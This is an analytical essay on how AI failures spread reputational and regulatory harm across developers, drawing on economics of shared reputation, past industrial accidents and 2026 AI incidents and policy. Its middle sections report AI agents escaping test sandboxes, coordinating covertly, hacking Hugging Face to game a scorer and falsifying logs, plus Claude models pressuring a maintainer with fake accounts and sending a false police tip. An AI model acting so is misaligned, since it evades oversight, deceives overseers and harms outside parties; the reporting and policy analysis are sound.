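A shared reputation invites free riding, and more so when many firms share it. Suppose each of ten equal firms can take a precaution that costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 5, spread evenly over all ten. A firm that pays for the precaution saves only 0.5 for itself, so it is better off not paying, however many of the others pay. So nobody pays, although if all ten did, each would spend 1 and save 5.

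With *n* equal firms and a shared loss of *L*, a precaution benefits the field if it costs less than *L*, but it benefits the firm paying for it only if it costs less than *L*/*n*. With four firms instead of ten, each would save 1.25 and would willingly pay 1 for the precaution. Likewise, a developer with more than a fifth of the AI business would have a selfish reason to take it.

The example also assumes that a careless firm suffers no more than its rivals. In practice, it also pays damages and loses its own customers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected a reputation for safety to help an AI company attract customers and talented staff. If the precaution also saved the firm 0.6 in private losses, the firm would save 1.1 in total, more than the precaution costs. Free riding would then affect only precautions that cost between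 1.1 and 5.6, which are worth taking for the field but not for the firm.

Precautions against the worst failures are the most likely to fall in that range. A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, any further damage falls on other people.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Developers who cared about the whole field as much as about themselves would not free ride, but they could still do the field great harm by mistake. Suppose five well-meaning developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. In general, if each of *N* developers has an independent chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of a release is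 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides whether the action happens, even though the errors tend to cancel out in the group's average. The more people there are, the further off the most optimistic estimate is likely to be. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but he thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

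Someone who knows about the curse can compensate by demanding a wider margin of safety. Bostrom and colleagues calculated this margin for a simple case, measuring value in units of the typical error. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. In a group of two, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and in a group of four, above 1. A developer should therefore hold back a release it thinks is barely worthwhile if anyone else in the field could have made the same release.

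The 41% figure is probably too high for AI, because developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors aren't independent. If all five relied on one flawed test, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 10%, but all five would make the mistake together. The figure also assumes that everyone is judging the same action. This is reasonable for a dangerous technique that any laboratory could publish, but less so when each company is deciding about its own model, because its competitors haven't examined that model and have no opinion for it to defer to.

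One benefit of having many independent decision-makers is that they rarely miss a good opportunity. If a model is safe, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that all five hold it back is 1 in 100,000. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, argues that letting people act independently is usually beneficial. That is probably right for most products, because a bad one does limited harm and its maker can withdraw it. The case for extra caution is much stronger for an open-weight model, or for a release that could bring restrictions on everyone.

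The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse, when one member of a group can block something that would benefit all of them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Any one developer could likewise block a slowdown that needs every developer's agreement.

### What share prices show

Economists have measured the damage to rivals with event studies, which compare a company's share price after an event with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents in the American chemical industry from 1980 to 2000 affected 735 companies with chemical operations. An average accident, which injured three or four employees, lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4% within five days.

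Before the Bhopal gas leak of December 1984, the average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1%. Barnett and King left out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. The effect became negligible after 1989, when the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety rules and public outreach.

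A loss of 1.1% is small for one company, but ten rivals of equal size would together lose 11% of one company's value, about eight times the loss of the company at fault. Bhopal seems to have made people see ordinary leaks as signs of a possible catastrophe. A Monsanto manager complained that minor spills had become "front page stuff", and insurers grew wary of anything involving chemicals. A major AI failure might do much of its damage to the field in the same way, by making later, smaller failures more harmful to everyone.

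The figure for the years before Bhopal is not very reliable, because only about 4% of the observations come from that period and they probably cover just a few accidents. It is also unclear how much Responsible Care contributed to the later improvement. After it began, accidents at member companies did less harm to rivals, while the harm from other accidents showed no clear change. But earlier research had found that members cut their pollution no faster than other companies, so the programme may have improved the industry's image more than its safety.

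Nuclear accidents also hurt companies that had nothing to do with them. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) covers 83 American electric utilities over the five weeks after the accident. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) reports those results and adds new ones for the three days after news of Chernobyl reached the stock market.

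| Accident | American utilities | Average change in share price, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | All 83 in the study | −4% |
| Three Mile Island | At least 20% nuclear | −6.6% |
| Three Mile Island | Using reactors from the same manufacturer | −6.9% |
| Chernobyl | No nuclear power | −0.2% (not statistically significant) |
| Chernobyl | More than 40% nuclear | −2.6% |
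| Chernobyl | Building nuclear plants | −4.5% |
| Chernobyl | Already in difficulty with regulators | −5.6% |

Investors marked down a utility's shares more the closer the utility was to the technology that had failed. This happened after Chernobyl even though almost all American reactors had a different and safer design. The utilities that lost most were still building plants or already in trouble with regulators, and those with plants near large populations did no worse than others. This suggests that investors worried more about new rules than about a second Chernobyl.

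Some studies dispute that the damage was so widespread. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident* finds no unusual losses once it allows for a change in how strongly utility shares moved with the market. But the accident may have caused that change, in which case the adjustment hides some of the harm. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* treats a nuclear accident as a problem for one firm, because utility shares were about as sensitive to the market after the accident as before. That doesn't rule out a large loss, since a share can fall 5% in a day and then move with the market as it did before.

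Studies also disagree about whether nuclear accidents hurt companies without reactors. Ferstl (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster*, describes a study of Chernobyl that found losses at all American utilities, including those without reactors. There is good evidence that the accidents hurt other nuclear companies, but much weaker evidence that they hurt the rest of the electricity industry.

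### When rivals gain

A failure can also send customers to rivals. Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal found in 1998 that after an air crash, other airlines' shares did better the more their routes overlapped with those of the airline involved. A passenger who no longer trusts one airline can book with another on the same route. An airline that flies elsewhere doesn't gain those passengers, but it can still lose people who have become afraid of flying.

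An invented example shows how the two effects compare. Five AI companies have 20 million customers each, and a failure at one drives away half of its customers. If those 10 million people split evenly among the four rivals, each rival grows to 22.5 million. But the failure may also persuade some people to give up AI altogether. If more than about 11% of the rivals' 90 million customers do so, the rivals end up with fewer than before the failure.

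So it matters whether people can tell who was at fault, and sometimes they can tell quickly. Bouzzine's *The Shareholder Value Effect of System Overloads* examines the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Investors marked down the utility FirstEnergy two trading days afterwards, while the official commission took almost eight months to name it as responsible.

But rivals can suffer even when people know who was at fault. Everybody knew that Chernobyl was a Soviet plant, but after an accident people also want to know whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, and governments may act on their fears. Schug's *The financial impact of the Fukushima reactor meltdown* put the loss to shareholders of three German nuclear companies at €6.94 billion. Investors had reassessed the risks of nuclear power, and Merkel's change of policy had reduced the companies' expected income.

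If a company fails and its customers move to a competitor, the company bears the whole commercial loss and its rivals profit. Each company therefore has a strong reason of its own to be careful, and there is little free riding. Protecting the field is a further reason for caution only when a failure would drive customers out of the market or bring rules that bind every company.

### Trout's analysis of frontier AI

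In December 2025 Trout applied these ideas to AI developers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups that insure AI products, and he wants governments to make developers insure against catastrophes. He therefore has a professional interest in concluding that markets alone leave developers too careless, although he says his employer did not pay for the research.

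Trout doesn't think a shared reputation distorts everything AI companies do. Consumers can judge a chatbot's everyday reliability fairly well, because reviewers and published tests show how often it makes things up. Consumers know less about what happens to their data, or about chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions. Business customers find it harder to foresee what a model will do once they rely on it widely. But insurers have begun to cover such risks, and some AI vendors promise to pay copyright claims made against their customers, so Trout sees less need for governments to step in.

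Trout's main concern is rare catastrophes. He acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of how these would affect AI companies, because none had happened, so he argues from the example of nuclear power. He expects both free riding and the unilateralist's curse. His example of the curse is an idealistic founder who wrongly believes he has made superhuman AI safe and releases it despite warnings from the few outsiders who know about it. Trout thinks that, in the extreme, the industry could collapse and consumers could lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

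The comparison with nuclear power probably exaggerates the shared damage. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies. When one utility's reactor failed, the others shared the harm and had almost nothing to gain, because they could not win its customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, many of whom can switch in minutes. Trout mentions that demand for air travel falls after fatal crashes, but he doesn't discuss the passengers who switch airlines. His case is stronger on new regulation, which a company can't escape by winning customers.

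Companies that share a reputation have a reason to prevent accidents, but one of Trout's examples shows that they can also have a reason to help cover them up. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other nuclear plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid more bad publicity, and the case ended abruptly.

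In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj calls the largest AI companies "hostages of one another". He adds that if one company deploys a dangerous model without proper safeguards, others may feel free to do the same. Anthropic has warned investors that incidents at other AI companies could affect its own business.

### Which AI failures would people blame on AI itself?

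One company's failure could raise a rival's sales within weeks, as customers switch, and still bring that rival under new restrictions a year later. Voters who react to the failure do so by choosing between politicians, who mostly write rules for whole categories of product.

People would probably blame a single company for a fault that its competitors had visibly avoided. If a careless update made one company's medical chatbot recommend dangerous doses while other chatbots gave the right ones, customers could switch and regulators could withdraw that one product, as they did with the 737 MAX. Weak security, or ignoring its own test results, would also suggest that the company alone was at fault. That explanation would be much less convincing if another company failed in the same way.

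Blame would be harder to confine to one company if nobody could tell which model was involved. Criminals might plan an attack with an open-weight model that strangers had modified many times, or with several companies' models. Regulators might then decide that the whole industry should pay, as the US government did with waste dumps. Some harms, such as widespread job losses, have no single culprit.

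Sometimes people would be right to blame the technology. If a model learned to deceive its supervisors because of a training method that every developer uses, its failure would be evidence that other models might be deceptive too. A competitor could not honestly reassure the public unless it had trained its model differently or had good evidence that its model had not learned to deceive.

When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, one could blame OpenAI for a test environment that failed to contain them, or see the attack as a sign of what advanced agents will do whichever company runs them. OpenAI's competitors had a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation. But Amodei used the incident to argue that the whole field should slow down, including his own company.

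## What have AI failures led to so far?

By December 2026, no AI failure had led a government to shut down frontier AI, even for a week. Smaller failures had prompted many responses, but most of those that took effect applied to one company or one kind of product. Bills in the US Congress that would bind every frontier developer were still proposals, and lawmakers had begun drafting some of them before the incidents they later cited.

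Governments can also impose field-wide rules without a failure. The EU's AI Act and a 2025 California law placed duties on all developers of the most capable models, and neither was a reaction to a particular accident.

### ChatGPT in Italy, chatbots for children and Grok

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. A bug had recently shown some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and payment details, and the authority also objected that nothing kept young children from using the service. OpenAI, the only company the order covered, blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy notices.

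Harm to children led California to regulate companion chatbots as a category. In 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. In 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old. That September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. A month later California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The law also covers companies that had not been accused of harm, but it does not regulate the training of frontier models.

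Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks, regulators in Britain, California and the EU opened investigations, and xAI restricted the image tool. The British government also promised to outlaw software made for undressing people in photographs. Other companies' image tools stayed on the market, probably because xAI had allowed what most of its competitors forbade.

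### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, ran in an isolated environment without internet access and had no permission to contact the others. Hundreds of agents escaped their environments, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

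The trouble had begun in training two months earlier, when agents found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared storage system, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They used the system as a message board, and some of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through OpenAI's network. Staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the storage system. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

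The attack on Hugging Face lasted from about 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July, when neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they took full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July finally led to an investigation. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the attack, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident" (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Axios, 2026).

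OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three investigators worked at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the day OpenAI published its own technical report. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Greenblatt’s (2026) summary of the same title. In *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, Leech and Fraser (2026) count 533 attackers. On either figure, roughly half of the agents that used the board took part.

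The two reports differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions. But METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. The agents suspected that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

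The damage was small. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on the company's site. OpenAI said that its models had broken into four accounts on four online services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explained that one belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company whose own systems were unharmed. A Hugging Face employee said that whenever an agent sent a potentially destructive command to the company's cloud, it asked only for a simulation. It was lucky that the agents showed this restraint and that the victim was another AI company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the breach could have struck ordinary people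 instead.

OpenAI had run the tests without many of the protections it uses in its public products. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make the agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. It estimated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards, so both findings come only from OpenAI. If they are right, a simple precaution would have prevented most of the harm with little or no delay. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

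### How alarming was it?

Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, ranked the attack among the biggest shocks in the history of AI. Leech and Fraser called it the most severe case yet of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Agents divided up the work, recruited some agents to sacrifice their own test results for the group, and tried to falsify records of their actions. Investigators found only a handful that considered telling a human, and none that did. Greenblatt gives a milder account of the deception, in which the agents mostly wanted to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and the false records they managed to create were easy to spot.

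Others thought the alarm was overblown. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server. He thought commentators who wrote about AI "civilizations" were repeating the industry's advertising. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* said that AI companies benefit from showing that their models are powerful and that they take the risks seriously.

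Higgins is right about the poor security, since OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop the agents. His suggestion that the agents were simply following instructions is less convincing. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task, and Leech and Fraser report that about 50 declined to join. The idea that OpenAI staged the attack as marketing is even harder to believe. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* pointed out that the company had hacked a partner, failed to notice for days and ended up dealing with law enforcement. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* granted that OpenAI might have botched the test environment and that models have cheated on tests for years, but still considered the incident a case of a misaligned AI going rogue.

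If the agents' tendency to cheat on impossible tasks came from reinforcement learning, which all the leading developers use, OpenAI's competitors could have the same problem. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, treated the incident as a guide to building better tests and did not consider it a reason to pause development.

### Incidents involving Anthropic's models

OpenAI's rivals soon had incidents of their own, which made it harder to blame the attack on OpenAI's carelessness alone. Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in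 AISI's incident* (2026) and said no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. The police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to find and report the incident than about the tip itself. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for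 all its internal evaluations.

None of this came close to the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but it made the problem look less like one company's fault, and politicians took it that way. In September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together as companies whose AI had escaped human control and hacked into others' systems.

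### The response in Washington

The FTC investigated individual companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. It was using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so any penalty would fall on a company that had broken the law. Anthropic warned that the investigation could still bring large costs and change how it designs its models.

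In August, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development, and warned that lawmakers would step in if they did not, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that their bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

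The demand for tighter control crossed party lines. According to Stan (2026) in *Hit the brakes*, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Donald Trump's first White House, both spoke in favor of it at an event in mid-September, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day. The same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) attributes their push to growing alarm in Congress.

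By early December lawmakers had put forward three less drastic proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.
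- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

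The White House gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Few other new demands on the whole field have a deadline that year.

### Which responses did the incidents cause?

The Hugging Face attack may have hastened two of the bills, but it can't have inspired them, because both drew on earlier drafts. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and cited the attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models on government orders. But the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Its incident-reporting duty also excludes events during structured testing, which is how the attack began. The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day as the Kill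 Switch Act, and its sponsors had taken its core from a draft seven weeks older, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, the Trump administration had dismissed national security concerns about AI. The announcement was about the model's abilities and involved no accident.

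The incidents had a clearer influence on what came later. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter to the Senate. They argued that "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents", together with whistleblowers' accounts, made binding federal standards necessary. This is close to what Birkland's work on disasters would predict, because organised groups were ready to use the attention.

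Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack at length in September and quoted the agents' messages. But he had been asking for a pause since March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The attack helps to explain his later demand for a ban on superintelligence much more than his wish to slow AI down. Warnings from insiders also mattered. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate, backed a pause after an AI researcher spoke publicly about the danger (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026).

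Of the three December proposals, the SAFE AI Act fits the summer's failures best. It would require evaluators to test models before a company uses them internally, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Its liability rule would cover the kind of damage Hugging Face suffered. But the elections may have mattered as much as the incidents, because the Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which gave their bills a better chance of passing.

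Rogue agents had little effect on the elections. Candidates campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, told his supporters "I do not work for data centers", one of several similar lines that Hendrix (2026) collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credited the Democrats' victory to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

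Those ballot measures may slow the field more than anything Congress has done. Voters approved more than 30 restrictions on data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US capacity, which developers need to train and run new models. A ban on data centres would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, and the campaign against data centres was under way months before the attack. A developer might reduce this opposition by paying for its own power supply, but not by delaying a model.

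| Response | Whom it affects | Status in December 2026 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | One company | OpenAI restored service after about four weeks | A data leak and privacy law |
| California's companion chatbot law, 2025 | One kind of product | In force | Harm to minors |
| Blocks on Grok, early 2026 | One product | Lifted within weeks | Sexualised images |
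| OpenAI's training pause | One company, by its own choice | Some work resumed under new controls in August | The Hugging Face attack |
| FTC demands | Named companies | Under way | Safety incidents, among other concerns |
| AI Kill Switch Act | All large developers | Proposed | Older concerns, with the attack as an example |
| FRONTIER Act | All frontier developers | Proposed, then revised | Older concerns, including Mythos |
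| Sanders and Casar's ban and pause | All developers of advanced AI | Proposed | The incidents and older concerns |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | All frontier developers | Proposed | Probably the incidents and the elections |
| Local limits on data centres | The whole field, indirectly | More than 30 ballot measures approved | Mainly electricity bills and other local concerns |

### Opinion polls before and after July 2026

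Most Americans wanted slower AI development long before the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters whether they would prefer to slow AI down or speed it up, and 72% chose slowing down while 8% chose speeding up. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80% of 3,128 adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which also favours strict limits, polled 2,000 adults about superhuman AI, and 64% thought that nobody should build it until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it.

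These questions are easy to agree with because they don't mention what a slowdown could mean for jobs, medicines or military strength. The Pew Research Center regularly asks a more neutral question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% of 11,004 adults in December 2022 to 52% of 11,201 in August 2023, and was still 50% of 5,023 in June 2025. The rise followed the launch of ChatGPT and a lot of news about AI, but no major AI failure.

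In December 2026 Hashim and colleagues reported a new poll for their newsletter *Transformer*, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Most voters already supported a slowdown in 2023, so the poll is weak evidence that the summer's incidents changed opinions. The incidents may have made voters care more about the issue, which would give politicians more reason to act. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* described growing fears of AI agents acting together after the attack. Other surveys measure something different. Respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos survey on data centres, for instance, may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

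### Could governments shut AI down completely?

A full shutdown, in which nobody could train or use frontier models, is very unlikely. Governments could much more easily stop companies from training new ones.

Open-weight models are one reason, because people who have downloaded one can keep running it whatever the law says. During the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). OpenAI expects open models to match the hacking abilities of its July agents soon. If a government switched off only the models that companies run on their own servers, criminals could keep using downloaded ones while defenders lost the best tools. Cato's analysts feared the same outcome from a pause. Training a new frontier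 model is easier to prevent, because it takes enormous data centres, which officials can find and disconnect from the grid.

The economy's dependence on AI investment is a weaker obstacle to a pause than it may seem. Warren, in *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), compared the debt behind the AI boom to the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. A sudden shutdown could set off the crash she feared, yet five months later she supported a pause. Germany and Japan accepted the cost of closing reactors, but they had other fuels, and businesses that rely on AI might have no such alternative. A freeze on new models would harm those businesses far less, because they could keep using the old ones. Investors did not seem to expect even a freeze after the midterm elections. Revell (2026) reported in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political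 landscape for AI* that analysts still expected heavy spending on AI in 2027.

Rivalry with China gives American politicians a reason to reject even limited restrictions. When Sanders proposed the moratorium on data centres in March, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, called it "idiocy" and said it would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Sanders responded by urging Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, to pause advanced AI in both countries. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips. Without a treaty or an effective blockade, an American shutdown would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and their open models would still reach American users.

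Any federal law also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The day after the elections, Hashim expected the Democrats to hold up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Even if all of them voted for a pause, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A disaster that killed many people might win those votes. Trump could also act alone, as Bannon urged him to do because Bannon thought Congress would take too long.

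## What does waiting cost, and what does it buy?

If governments are unlikely to shut AI down, a developer that delays a model to prevent a shutdown may give up a lot for little protection. People who want AI companies to move fast argue that waiting deprives the public of the benefits, lets less careful competitors or hostile states gain ground, and delays what the developer can learn only from real use.

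### The benefits people go without

The first argument for speed is that AI could save people from disease. Amodei wants to slow down, yet he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each month of delay in building it would mean about 2.5 million more deaths.

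People lose far less than that if a developer delays a single model by a month. Customers keep the previous model while they wait, competitors may offer something similar, and a new drug still has to go through clinical trials however quickly AI designs it. The loss is one month of the new model's advantage over the best alternative.

Driverless cars allow a firmer estimate, because the number of people killed by human drivers is known. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the American think tank RAND, compared rules that would let driverless cars go on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. It modelled 500 scenarios that differed in how fast people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved and how safe ordinary cars became.

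RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven in the United States after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. Buyers then trust the cars more and adopt them a decade faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting therefore leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay.

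Early release saves more lives partly because the cars learn from the miles they drive, and partly because people take decades to replace their cars, so a late start leaves human drivers on the road for longer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all of the other futures over the short term, and in all of them over the long term.

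All of this depends on regulators being able to tell when a car is 10% safer than a human driver. Kalra admitted that nobody yet knew how to show that. If the cars were instead 10% more dangerous, early release would cause extra deaths until somebody noticed.

The figures also assume that people tolerate the crashes. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver still kills many people, and in TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves worried that an unprepared public might get the technology "put on ice for 20 years". A freeze of that length would not overturn the result. If it began soon after the 2020 launch, the cars would return in about 2040, the same year as under the strict rule, and would save roughly as many lives if engineers had kept improving them. A permanent ban could overturn the result. If only the early launch risked one,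 launching early would still save more lives on average as long as that risk was below 47%.

That is a wide margin, but only because the alternative is to wait 20 years. The comparison says much less about a delay of a few months, which costs far fewer lives and might still prevent a ban. Kalra herself thought the best time to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (Her husband was then president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.)

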